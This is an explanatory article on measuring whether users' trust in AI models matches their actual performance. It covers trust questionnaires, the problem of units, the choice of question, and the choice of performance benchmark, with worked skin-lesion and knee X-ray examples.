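# Measuring Whether Users' Trust in an AI Model Matches Its Performance

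## What calibrated trust means

Trust calibration is how closely people's trust in a system matches its performance. A user's trust in an AI model is well calibrated when it is high where the model is usually right and low where it is often wrong. The idea comes from research on automation in cockpits, control rooms and factories, where operators had to decide when to leave a machine running and when to take over. Researchers now study the same decision in people who ride in automated cars or get a model's advice on a diagnosis.

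*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review on which most later work builds, opens with examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after a navigation fault and ran aground because the crew never intervened. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the potential benefit of automation. The first kind of failure is usually called misuse and the second disuse.

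### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See sort these definitions using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They place trust among the attitudes and reliance, which means acting on a system's output, at the end of the chain.

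Trustworthiness is a system's actual capability and dependability, whatever users think of it. According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a machine on its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Most calibration studies deal only with performance. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) acknowledge this as a limitation of their own survey, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, because two equally capable systems can differ in how ethically they behave.

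Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) argue in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* that trustworthiness depends on the standards of the person who does the trusting. A novice who would be less accurate working alone may rightly find a diagnostic model with 85 per cent accuracy good enough, while an expert may want 95 per cent. For measurement, it helps to separate how often the model is right, which depends on the model and the cases, from whether that is often enough, which depends on the user.

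Trust, trustworthiness and reliance are distinct, so a person can rely on a trustworthy system without trusting it. For example, a woman is driving to the airport in a city she does not know. Her navigation app finds a good route on nineteen trips out of twenty, so it is trustworthy. She does not trust it, because last month it led her to a closed bridge, but she follows it anyway because she has no map and only forty minutes to catch her flight. A researcher who watched only her driving would mistake her reliance for well-placed trust.

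Conversely, people who trust a system may still do a task themselves when a mistake would have serious consequences, as Schlicker and colleagues point out, or when switching the system on takes more effort than it saves. In an early experiment by Bauhs and Cooke (1994), information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023).

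### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities, and credit the idea to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994). In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) give Muir's version in its strictest form, in which trust corresponds exactly to the system's objective capabilities and actual performance.

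On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Above the line is overtrust, where trust is higher than performance warrants, and below it is undertrust, where trust is lower. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but "undertrust" is the better word because someone who expects a model to be right 80 per cent of the time when it is right 95 per cent of the time trusts it too little without distrusting it. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) gives ChatGPT as an example of overtrust, since many early users trusted its output before anyone noticed that it had invented some of the citations.

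Being right about the general level is only part of the matter. Lee and See's second property, resolution, is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Resolution is poor when a wide range of capability produces only a narrow range of trust. Suppose that two people have used three transcription programs and say what percentage of sentences they expect each to get right (the figures are invented):

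| | Program A | Program B | Program C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 60 | 80 | 94 | 78 |
| Anna's estimate | 75 | 78 | 81 | 78 |
| Ben's estimate | 45 | 65 | 79 | 63 |

Anna's average estimate is exactly right, so a study that compared only averages would miss her errors. The best and worst programs differ by 34 points, but her estimates for them differ by only 6. She overtrusts program A by 15 points and undertrusts program C by 13. Ben undertrusts every program by 15 points, so his estimates match the differences between them exactly. He needs to learn that the programs are better than he thinks, but telling Anna the same would increase her overtrust of program A.

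Anna's pattern occurs in real experiments. Wischnewski and colleagues report that people generally distinguish reliable systems from unreliable ones, but in some studies trusted the unreliable ones too much and the reliable ones too little.

Resolution can also be measured on the outputs of a single model, as how well the user tells correct outputs from incorrect ones. From here on, discrimination means resolution measured this way. A user who rates every answer from an 80-per-cent-accurate model at 80 per cent has the right average trust but no discrimination, and so cannot tell which answers to check.

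The third property is specificity, which can be functional or temporal. Trust has high functional specificity when it reflects the capabilities of particular functions or modes, and low functional specificity when it reflects only the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes over time and across circumstances. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of an automated car that drives reliably in dry weather but less reliably in rain. A driver whose trust has high temporal specificity trusts the car less once the rain starts, while one whose trust has low temporal specificity adjusts only to long-run changes. A researcher who asked only one question about "the car" at the end of the month could not tell the two drivers apart.

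People are not especially good at limiting their distrust to the system or component that failed. Wischnewski and colleagues describe one experiment in which a subsystem's failure reduced trust in the whole system, and another in which a single inaccurate system lowered participants' trust in similar but unconnected systems.

Trust can also match capability by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) records a stricter standard from the automation literature, under which trust is appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a visitor who trusts an online shop because of its polished design. The shop may deserve that trust, but the visitor has no evidence about the quality of the goods and would have trusted an equally polished fraud. Because a match at one level of performance can't rule out luck, experimenters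 have good reason to vary a system's performance and see whether trust changes with it.

The reverse error is to blame users for what they could not have known. A person can weigh all the available evidence sensibly and still misjudge a model if nothing on the screen shows that it performs badly on the case at hand. Schlicker and colleagues call such a judgment justified but inaccurate. The remedy is to give users better information.

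### Why more trust is not a better result

A rise in users' trust is an improvement only if it brings their trust closer to the model's actual performance, so trust data alone can't show whether calibration has improved. Suppose a new explanation feature raises users' average estimate of a model's accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, the gap between estimate and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 5, but if it is right 55 per cent of the time, the gap grows from 5 points to 20. Most of the industry guidelines that Mehrotra and colleagues examined aim to build users' trust, and only one, Google's PAIR guidebook, gives considerations for calibrating it.

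Lee and See advise, "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), an experiment on explanations for lay users, starts from the same position and adds that trust judgments should track what the system can do under the conditions users actually experience. A model's accuracy on other cases may not reflect what it can do under those conditions.

Wischnewski and colleagues excluded from their survey any study that merely compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing how well the system performs. This rule removed various medical papers, many of which tried to raise trust regardless of what the system could do, and left only two studies from that field.

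A human-like appearance or a good brand reputation can raise trust in a system without making it more reliable. Explanations can also mislead. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Reducing users' trust is no better as a general aim than increasing it. In the review by Mehrotra and colleagues, 45 per cent of the articles with a user study focused on detecting overtrust, and undertrust often went unexamined. If a study counts only the errors users accept, a warning can score well even when it leads them to reject good advice.

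### The model's confidence and the user's trust

In machine learning, "calibration" usually describes the confidence scores that many models attach to their outputs. The scores are calibrated if, among all the outputs with a score of 90 per cent, about 90 per cent are correct. Checking this requires only the scores and the outcomes, not users. Trust calibration instead compares a person's judgment with the outcomes.

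A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated when users' trust is not, and vice versa. A model may produce excellent confidence scores that users never see or choose to ignore. Another may attach 95 per cent confidence to outputs that are right only 70 per cent of the time, but an experienced user may have learned to discount the figure. When an interface displays the scores, they become part of the evidence on which people base their trust. Mehrotra and colleagues report that displaying confidence can help people calibrate their trust, though it does not necessarily improve their decisions. They also report that the scores of machine-learning classifiers are not always well calibrated, and that poorly calibrated scores can mislead users about how much to trust the model.

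It is less clear how far unreliable cues lead users astray. Wischnewski and colleagues describe one study in which unreliable uncertainty cues led participants to overtrust, and another in which participants given false reliability figures soon disregarded them and judged by the reliability they observed. Perhaps people quickly discard an inaccurate score when they can see the outcomes. Either way, a developer who has shown that a model's confidence is calibrated has not yet shown whether users' trust matches the model's performance.

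### What a measurement needs

To measure trust calibration, a researcher needs a trust judgment, a record of performance, a common scale and a rule of comparison.

A trust judgment is any report by a user of how much they trust a model or one of its outputs. A performance benchmark is the figure from the model's performance record that this judgment is compared with, such as the model's accuracy on the cases the user saw. Wischnewski and colleagues included a study in their survey only if it had both, along with some way of matching them.

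Most designs have trouble putting trust and capability on a common scale. Wischnewski and colleagues note that the two lie on different scales and that researchers can observe neither directly. Schlicker and colleagues likewise find it unclear how a degree of trust could match a characteristic of a system. Suppose a participant averages 5.2 on a seven-point trust questionnaire about a model with 82 per cent accuracy. Dividing 5.2 by 7 gives 74 per cent, but researchers have no basis for reading that as "trusts the model to be right 74 per cent of the time", so they can't conclude that the participant undertrusts the model. Researchers can instead ask for a quantity in the same unit as the benchmark, such as the share of outputs the participant expects to be correct, although expected accuracy is narrower than trust.

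*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that monitors trust while people use an AI system, subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, M, from an estimate of the person's trust, H. The gap, Δ = H − M, counts as overtrust if it is above a threshold τ, as undertrust if it is below −τ, and as good calibration otherwise. With H at 0.80 and M at 0.65, the gap is 0.15, which is overtrust if τ is 0.10 and good calibration if τ is 0.20. The designer chooses the threshold, and *CRiDiT* recommends a lower one where the risks are higher. The subtraction is meaningful only if H and M share a scale, which has to be established separately.

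### How researchers measure it in practice

Researchers measure trust in many different ways. Wischnewski and colleagues searched more than 1,000 papers and kept 96 that tried to calibrate trust and matched it in some way with what the system could do. Sixteen used the Trust in Automation Scale by Jian and colleagues, a standard questionnaire. At least five used a scale by McKnight and colleagues, and at least two used one by Merritt and colleagues. Others used a single question of their own, recorded what participants did, or, in a few cases, measured brain activity or eye movements. Researchers most often combined questionnaires with measures of behaviour.

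Methods of comparing trust with reliability vary as much as the measures of trust. The most common method tests whether people trust a highly reliable system more than an unreliable one. Anna would pass that test because her estimates rise with accuracy. The test shows whether people rank systems in the right order, but it cannot detect overtrust or undertrust of either one. Other studies correlate trust with reliability, which also reveals little about whether the level of trust is right. Ben's estimates correlate perfectly with the true accuracy, yet they are all 15 points too low. A third group, 18 papers, compared participants' reliance with an ideal amount, although people may rely on a system to save themselves work rather than because they trust it. Wischnewski and colleagues advise against the first method in particular and ask researchers to choose measures that can identify overtrust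 and undertrust.

Mehrotra and colleagues narrowed 1,697 records published between 2012 and mid-2022 to 65 papers. About 40 per cent of these measured trust as a belief, mostly by self-report, about 26 per cent through behaviour, and about 20 per cent through both. The remaining 14 per cent presented frameworks or theory without a user study. The papers also varied in their terms, with 16 using "calibrated trust", 8 "appropriate reliance" and 6 "warranted trust". Authors often used such terms interchangeably. Of the articles the reviewers sought to retrieve in full, 312 (75.3 per cent) did not define appropriate trust or any related concept.

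Researchers still mix trust with reliance and other measures. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a paper on how people check the answers of language models, lists the current measures as how often participants agree with the AI, the accuracy of their final answers, their confidence in their own judgment and their perceived trust. Only the last directly measures their trust in the system. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* finds that researchers have used the number of times people follow a model's predictions to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance. That count would classify the driver on her way to the airport as trusting her app completely because she follows its directions.

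## Choosing the question to ask participants

The wording of a trust question limits what a researcher can compare the answers with. Only answers in the same unit as the model's accuracy can show whether people trust it too much or too little. The main choices are these:

| Question | Form of the answer | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Global questionnaire: "I am confident in the AI", "The AI is reliable" and similar statements | Agreement on 5 or 7 points, averaged into a score | Scores from other groups, or from the same people at another time |
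| Case-wise trust slider: "How much do you trust this output?" | 0 to 100, with no unit | Ratings of other outputs, such as correct against incorrect ones |
| Case-wise probability: "How likely is it that this output is correct?" | 0 to 100 per cent | Whether that output was correct; on average, the share of outputs that were |
| Frequency estimate: "How many of these 20 outputs were correct?" | 0 to 20 | The number of the 20 that were correct |

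The slider is good enough for measuring discrimination, which depends only on whether participants rate correct outputs higher than incorrect ones, but it can't show whether their ratings are too high overall. A frequency estimate can show whether participants overestimate the model's performance, but it gives one number for the whole batch, so it doesn't identify which outputs they doubted. Case-wise probabilities measure both discrimination and overall overestimation.

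### The standard questionnaires

Most studies nevertheless use a questionnaire. The most common is a scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, which goes by several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale, the Trust between People and Automation scale and the Checklist for Trust. It has twelve statements, which participants rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers who study AI often replace "the system" with "the AI" and seldom check whether the altered scale still works.

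The Trust in AI Scale (TAIS) is newer and longer. *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* lists its dimensions as ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness, vigilance and global trust. The developers tested an initial 57 statements on 883 people. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* used the resulting 30-item version, with five answer options per statement. In a conference abstract, Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues report that one general trust factor and five specific ones account for the answers, which suggests that an overall score makes sense for this scale.

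A study should cite the scale's developers as well as its name, because an unrelated questionnaire is also called the Trust in AI Scale. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used the unrelated questionnaire, an eleven-item scale by Choung and colleagues that separates "human-like trust" from "functionality trust". Scores from the two scales are not comparable.

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) was developed in defence research. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, explain that researchers had until recently judged trust by watching whether people relied on the systems, and needed a way to measure the trust itself. TOAST has nine statements, four about how well the person understands the system and five about how well it performs. Researchers should keep the two scores separate, since someone who understands a bad system perfectly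 ought to score high on understanding and low on performance.

Many of these statements ask about the system's qualities rather than the user's trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the field's methods, notes that items in the Jian scale correspond closely to ability, integrity and benevolence, which are reasons to trust something. It also finds that newcomers often write their own questions without validating them.

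### What the validation studies found

Validating a questionnaire means checking, among other things, that its items belong together and that scores change when they should. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the Jian scale this way with 1,485 US residents. Each participant watched two videos, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot, and filled in the scale after each. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

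Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. A model with a single factor fitted badly. Its comparative fit index was .887 (they wanted at least .95), and its root mean square error of approximation was .157 (they wanted less than .06).

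The answers fell instead into a trust group and a distrust group. "I am wary of the AI" belonged about equally to both, and "I am familiar with the AI" had little in common with the other items. When the researchers removed those two statements and used a two-factor model, the fit index rose to .961, but the error measure was still .110. When they analysed the four videos separately, the model fitted adequately only for the failing chatbot.

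Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to average the six remaining trust items and the four remaining distrust items separately, rather than reverse the distrust items and combine all ten into one score. They give the example of a person who trusts a chatbot to write poems but always checks its scientific references. Suppose she scores 6 out of 7 on both trust and distrust, while a man who has barely used a chatbot scores 2 on both. Reversing a distrust score means subtracting it from 8, so her 6 becomes 2 and his 2 becomes 6. If trust and distrust count equally, both people get a combined score of 4, even though she has learned when to trust the chatbot and he has no opinion yet.

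*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about the same scale. In its first two studies, 540 people read descriptions of AI applications whose performance or integrity was either good or bad, and trust scores were much higher for the good ones. For performance, the difference was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations. This data also produced two factors, but the paper accepts a single total because answers to the twelve items were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha of .94). It suggests the second factor could be a by-product of the negative wording.

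High consistency doesn't prove that trust and distrust are a single factor, because two strongly correlated factors can also produce it. In the video experiment, trust and distrust had a correlation of −.67, which is strong but leaves more than half of the variance unshared. Distrust was also more closely associated with negative emotions, and trust with positive ones. The Army Research Laboratory has also re-analysed trust data with two factors. Reporting two scores is safer because readers can combine them later but can't split a published total.

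For trust calibration, the more serious limitation is that both papers only compared good systems with bad ones, so neither could show what score would be appropriate for a model with 85 per cent accuracy. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, asked whether the Jian scale biases people towards favourable ratings. A constant bias would have little effect on a comparison between two groups, but it would prevent researchers from reading a score as a level of trust.

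### The US military's search for a standard

In 2023 the US Department of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), partly to find agreed ways of measuring trust in military AI. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes work by an Army laboratory responsible for developing standards for AI-enabled weapons. The laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers at six kinds of event, from a table-top war game to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. At some events, soldiers answered questions about trust before training, after training and after using the equipment.

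Mezzacappa and colleagues thought that general questionnaires missed what matters in battle, so they wrote their own with help from experienced soldiers. Their questionnaire asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" on tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. A factor analysis found four factors, one of which made little sense, and the researchers concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust. They suspected that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once, and they plan to revise the questionnaire.

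CaTE's experience suggests that tailoring questions to a setting is harder than it seems. Even with successfully revised questions, researchers would still have trouble comparing trust with performance, because a soldier who agrees that a drone is as good as a comrade has not estimated how often the drone hits the right target.

### The problem of units

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, participants scored an average of about 3.9 on the TAIS, which runs from 1 to 5. To convert this to a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers subtract the lowest possible score and divide by the range: (3.9 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.725, or about 0.73. If the model is right 73 per cent of the time, the two numbers match, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the participants are perfectly calibrated.

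But 0.73 is only a position on a questionnaire scale. A participant who chooses "agree" for every favourable statement gets 0.75, whether she expects the model to be right 70 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. The choice of formula is also a convention. Dividing 3.9 by 5 gives 0.78, and nothing about trust makes one formula better than the other, yet their results differ by more than many of the gaps that calibration studies are designed to detect.

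The video experiment shows how misleading it can be to read a trust score as a percentage. The chatbot in the successful video made no mistakes, and its average trust score was 4.53 out of 7, or 0.59 after rescaling. Read as a percentage, that score would mean that people who had just watched the chatbot get everything right expected it to be wrong about 40% of the time. It is far more likely that they were unwilling to say that it "provides security" or "has integrity" after watching only a short video.

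Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, ask what a 5 on a seven-point trust scale means, and whether the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Nobody knows, because the scale gives only the order of the answers, not the distance between them. Benk and colleagues also ask how to compare the same trust score for an automated car when a failure would cause a delay and when it would kill a passenger.

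The TAIS questionnaire also covers transparency and unbiasedness, so a developer could raise scores by explaining the model better without making it more accurate. A researcher who subtracted accuracy from the rescaled score would then record an increase in overtrust, even if users expected as many errors as before.

Suppose that people who use a model with 80 per cent accuracy score 3.9 on average on a trust questionnaire. A researcher who converts scores into accuracies by treating 3.9 as 80 per cent is assuming that those people's trust was right, which is what the study was meant to find out. The researcher could instead ask people for both a questionnaire score and the accuracy they expect, and relate the two, but the conversion is unnecessary once the researcher has the expected accuracy.

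A slider labelled "trust" that participants set for each case has the same problem, though less obviously. Its scale of 0 to 100 looks like percentages, but a participant who sets it to 70 might mean a 70 per cent chance that the model is correct, fairly strong trust, or enough trust to act on. Only a question that asks for a probability or a frequency gives answers in the same unit as accuracy.

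### Attempts at a ratio scale

*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a game to compare trust, reliance and capability on ratio scales, which have equal steps and a true zero, so that 80 is twice as much as 40. The paper sets out a design for about 100 participants but reports no results.

In the game, puzzle pieces move along a conveyor belt, and the player shares the sorting with a program called Otto. Otto never sorts a piece wrongly but gets to only 20, 50 or 80 per cent of its pieces in time, depending on the round. The player can change Otto's share of the work at any moment, and this share measures reliance. After every 20 pieces the belt stops, and the player reports how much she trusts Otto and how much she trusts her own ability. The game sets the belt's speed so that each player, working alone, would sort about 80 per cent of the pieces.

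Otto's share of the work is a ratio, so 40 per cent is twice 20 per cent, but it need not match Otto's capability, even for a player who knows that capability exactly. Suppose, for simplicity, that she can sort 80 pieces in every 100 without error and has no time for the rest. Her best choice is to give Otto the other 20, whether it will sort 20, 50 or 80 per cent of them correctly, because she would sort any further piece correctly herself. Her reliance therefore stays at 20 per cent in all three rounds. A researcher who subtracted capability from reliance would find a perfect match in the first round and a shortfall of 60 percentage points in the last, even though the player made the best choice in both.

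Benk and colleagues mention another approach, in which theorists calculate trust from quantities such as how much monitoring a person plans to do and how much she has at stake. They knew of no study of human–AI interaction that had applied it. Minutes of monitoring are also a ratio scale, with a true zero, but comparing them with a model's accuracy would require converting them into an expected error rate. To do that, researchers would need to know how burdensome the person finds a minute of checking and how bad she thinks an error would be.

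### Probabilities against frequencies

Case-wise probabilities and frequency estimates are both in the right unit, so they should agree. If a participant gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … p₂₀ for twenty outputs, her expected number of correct outputs should be their sum, even if the model's errors cluster. Someone whose probabilities average 78 per cent should therefore say that about 15.6 of the 20 outputs were correct.

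People often give a lower number when asked what share of their answers were right than when asked how confident they are in each one. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and had them state their confidence in each answer they chose. After every 50 questions, participants also estimated how many they had got right. On an ordinary set of quiz questions, average confidence was more than ten percentage points above the share of correct answers, while the estimated counts were close to the truth.

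Their explanation is that the two questions make people think of different evidence. A person asked which of two cities is larger might remember that one has a well-known football team, and her confidence reflects how often that clue works. Quiz writers like questions where the usual clues mislead, so her confidence is too high. When she estimates how many answers she got right, she thinks instead about how well she usually does in quizzes. When the researchers drew the cities at random, average confidence was about right and the estimated counts were too low, which supports this explanation.

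The answer scale may also contribute. With two possible answers, participants reported confidence between 50 and 100 per cent, so someone who was guessing could err only upwards, whereas the estimated count could be too high or too low. When users judge an AI model's outputs, the probability scale should run from 0 to 100 per cent, because a user may be fairly sure that an output is wrong.

These participants were judging their own answers, and the gap may be larger or smaller when people judge a model's. But the same mechanism could easily apply, because a fluent explanation may make a single output look convincing, while a question about twenty outputs may remind the user of what she has heard about AI errors. The choice of question can even reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose 14 of the 20 outputs were correct, and the participant whose probabilities average 78 per cent says afterwards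 that 13 were. She overtrusts the model by 8 percentage points if we use her probabilities, but undertrusts it by 5 if we use her count.

The probabilities are closer to what a participant thinks when she decides whether to accept a particular output, and the count is closer to what she would tell a colleague who asked whether the model is any good, so neither is the true answer. A study should report both and name its main measure before collecting data.

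### Order and timing

A participant can rate an output before or after giving her own answer. If she answers first, she will probably judge the output partly by whether it agrees with her. Answering first is realistic for a dermatologist, who would form an opinion of a mole anyway, but less so for a patient using an app. It can also change behaviour. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites an experiment in which people over-relied on AI less when they had to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. A study that adds this step to a task that normally lacks it is measuring trust under an intervention.

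Asking for the rating after the final decision has a different drawback, because a participant who has just accepted an output may rate it highly to justify her decision. Asking before the decision avoids this but may lead her to make a decision that fits her rating. If both effects are a concern, researchers can have half the participants rate first and half decide first, then compare the groups to see how much the order matters. Either way, the rating has to come before the participant learns the correct answer, because a later rating would measure her memory instead of her trust.

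Asking about trust may also change it. Someone who would have accepted twenty outputs without a thought may start looking for mistakes if she is asked after each one whether it is correct. She may also repeat her previous rating out of habit, or base her final count on the ratings she remembers giving. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* warns that a twelve-item questionnaire interrupts people's work with an AI system and may influence that work, so researchers usually give it only at the end of a task. But *Measurement of Trust in Automation* points out that infrequent ratings can miss changes in trust. The first paper offers a three-item version for repeated use.

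A researcher can measure the effect of asking by giving some participants the same outputs without the case-wise question. If their final counts and decisions resemble those of participants who were asked, the question probably had little effect. The researcher can also ask after randomly selected outputs, so that participants can't tell when a question is coming. The belt in the sorting game stops at regular intervals, which interrupts players less than a question about every piece would but lets them prepare for the question.

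### A recommended set of questions

For a study with twenty outputs, the following questions cover most purposes:

1. Before the first output: "Of the 20 outputs you are about to see, how many do you expect to be correct?"
2. After each output, before the participant makes a decision or learns the answer: "How likely is it that this output is correct?", from 0 per cent (certainly wrong) to 100 per cent (certainly correct).
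3. After the last output: "How many of the 20 outputs do you think were correct?"
4. At the very end: "I am confident in the AI", "The AI is reliable" and "I can trust the AI", each from 1 to 7.

The main measure should usually be the participant's estimate of the probability that each output is correct, since it shows both whether trust is too high and whether the participant can tell good outputs from bad. One question per output is enough. In the skin-lesion study, participants answered separate questions about trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, and their answers correlated at .87 to .93. In the instructions, researchers should explain what counts as correct, especially if the model gives a score rather than a verdict. They should also explain that 50 per cent means "as likely right as wrong", because some people use it to mean "no idea".

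The two counts take little time to collect. The first records what participants expected before they had any experience of the model, so a researcher can see whether seeing twenty outputs changed their expectations. The second provides a check on the probabilities and is the only estimate of realised performance from participants who skip the case-wise question. About a quarter of the sample should skip that question, or more if the budget allows.

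The three statements come from the short form in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In two further studies with 362 people, scores on them were higher for more trustworthy systems and predicted whether people intended to use the AI, much as the full scale did. The statements allow comparison with the many studies that used the Jian scale, and they capture some of what an accuracy estimate leaves out, such as a user's reluctance to trust a model she knows is accurate. A study of distrust should use the ten items that Scharowski and colleagues kept, with two separate scores. Researchers should report results from either version on the original scale of 1 to 7, so that readers don't mistake them for percentages.

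## Choosing the cases and the performance benchmark

Researchers can summarise a model's performance in several ways, and the choice of benchmark can turn overtrust into undertrust.

### One rating, seven benchmarks

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked lay people to screen 15 photographs of skin lesions for cancer with the help of an image classifier. Three lesions were melanomas and twelve were harmless moles. The classifier got 12 of the 15 right:

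| | Output "cancer" | Output "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless mole | 2 | 10 |

Suppose a participant rates every output as 70 per cent likely to be correct. The table below compares her rating with seven benchmarks. Her rating and the model's average confidence are invented, but the other figures describe the real classifier.

| Benchmark | Value (%) | Signed gap (points) |
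|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stated to users (here, accuracy on the developers' validation images) | 83 | −13 |
| Accuracy on the cases seen (12 of 15) | 80 | −10 |
| Precision: share of "cancer" outputs that were right (2 of 4) | 50 | +20 |
| Recall: share of melanomas the model found (2 of 3) | 67 | +3 |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 57 | +13 |
| The model's own average confidence | 88 | −18 |
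| Correctness of a single output | 100 or 0 | −30 or +70 |

The user undertrusts the model by 10 points if the benchmark is accuracy and overtrusts it by 20 points if the benchmark is precision. Both results are calculated correctly, but only accuracy matches the question she answered.

Accuracy on the cases seen is the right benchmark for the average of the case-wise probabilities and for a final count of correct outputs. Scoring the outputs one at a time gives the same average gap. Her gap is −30 on each of the 12 correct outputs and +70 on each of the 3 incorrect ones, which averages −10.

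Stated accuracy is a suitable benchmark for an estimate that participants give before they see the first output, when they have little else to go on. Researchers should check where the stated figure comes from. The same classifier was right on 97 per cent of its training images, and the participant's gap would be −27 if measured against that figure.

Precision is the right benchmark only for ratings of the four "cancer" outputs. Someone who understood this model's record perfectly would rate those outputs at 50 per cent (2 of 4) and the "benign" ones at 91 per cent (10 of 11), for an average of 80 across all 15. Our participant, who rates every output at 70, overtrusts the "cancer" outputs by 20 points and undertrusts the "benign" ones by 21. Comparing only the overall averages, 70 and 80, would show a 10-point gap and miss both errors.

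Recall depends on which lesions really are melanomas, and the participant doesn't know that when she gives her rating. The study therefore needs a separate question about recall, such as "Out of every 100 melanomas, how many would this model find?" This may be the question patients care about most.

F1 is useful for comparing models, but it isn't a probability, so it can't be the correct answer to any question about trust. It also depends on which class the researcher calls positive. If the model's job were to find harmless moles, the same 15 outputs would have an F1 of 87 per cent instead of 57.

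*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* compared participants' judgments with the model's stated accuracy and with its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on the cases they saw. Trust ratings for individual cases came closest to accuracy, while questionnaire scores came closest to recall. The paper warns that these matches may be due to chance. With so many possible benchmarks, one will often be close to participants' answers, whatever those answers are, so researchers should choose the benchmark before they collect data.

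### The model's confidence as a benchmark

A model's overall accuracy is little help in judging whether a particular output is reliable. Li and Steyvers (2025) make this point in *Beyond Accuracy* and argue that confidence scores are especially valuable for judging single outputs. A good confidence score would also make a good benchmark for individual cases, because it doesn't jump to 0 or 100 depending on how the case turned out.

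The model's score has to be calibrated before it is compared with users' ratings. On 50 test images, the cancer probabilities from Cao and colleagues' classifier were off by 11 points on average. Rescaling cut the average error to 6 points, but the error in the worst band of scores was still 14 points. A 10-point gap between a user's rating and such a score could easily come from the model's error rather than the user's. The user may also have information the model lacks, such as that a mole has changed since last month.

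Researchers also need to check what a displayed score means. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) studied students who judged knee X-rays with AI help. The interface showed a score on which 0 per cent meant that the model was undecided and 100 per cent that it was certain, so a probability of 85 per cent appeared as 70 per cent. A researcher who used the displayed score as the benchmark would find 15 points of overtrust in a student who rated that output at 85 per cent.

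### Who decides what is correct

All these benchmarks except the confidence score need an answer key, and experts may disagree about it. In the X-ray study, 51 high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knees. The model was right on 35 of the 50 (70 per cent), according to the labels in a public image collection. Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the images again without seeing the old labels. The panel placed 23 of the 50 in the doubtful grade between healthy and diseased.

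On the 27 clear images, the model was right 21 times, or 78 per cent. Its accuracy on all 50 images is 70 per cent if the 23 doubtful knees count as healthy and 60 per cent if they count as diseased. A student who expected the model to be right 70 per cent of the time could therefore be 8 points too low, exactly right or 10 points too high.

The students' measured over-reliance, the share of trials in which they went along with a wrong output, fell from 15.6 to 7.8 per cent when the same decisions were scored against the panel's key. Leaving out the doubtful images lowered it to 11.4 per cent, and the new labels for the remaining images accounted for the rest of the drop. The panel's key isn't necessarily better, since its three members agreed on exact grades only slightly more often than chance would predict. When experts disagree this much, a study should report the gap under each defensible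 key.

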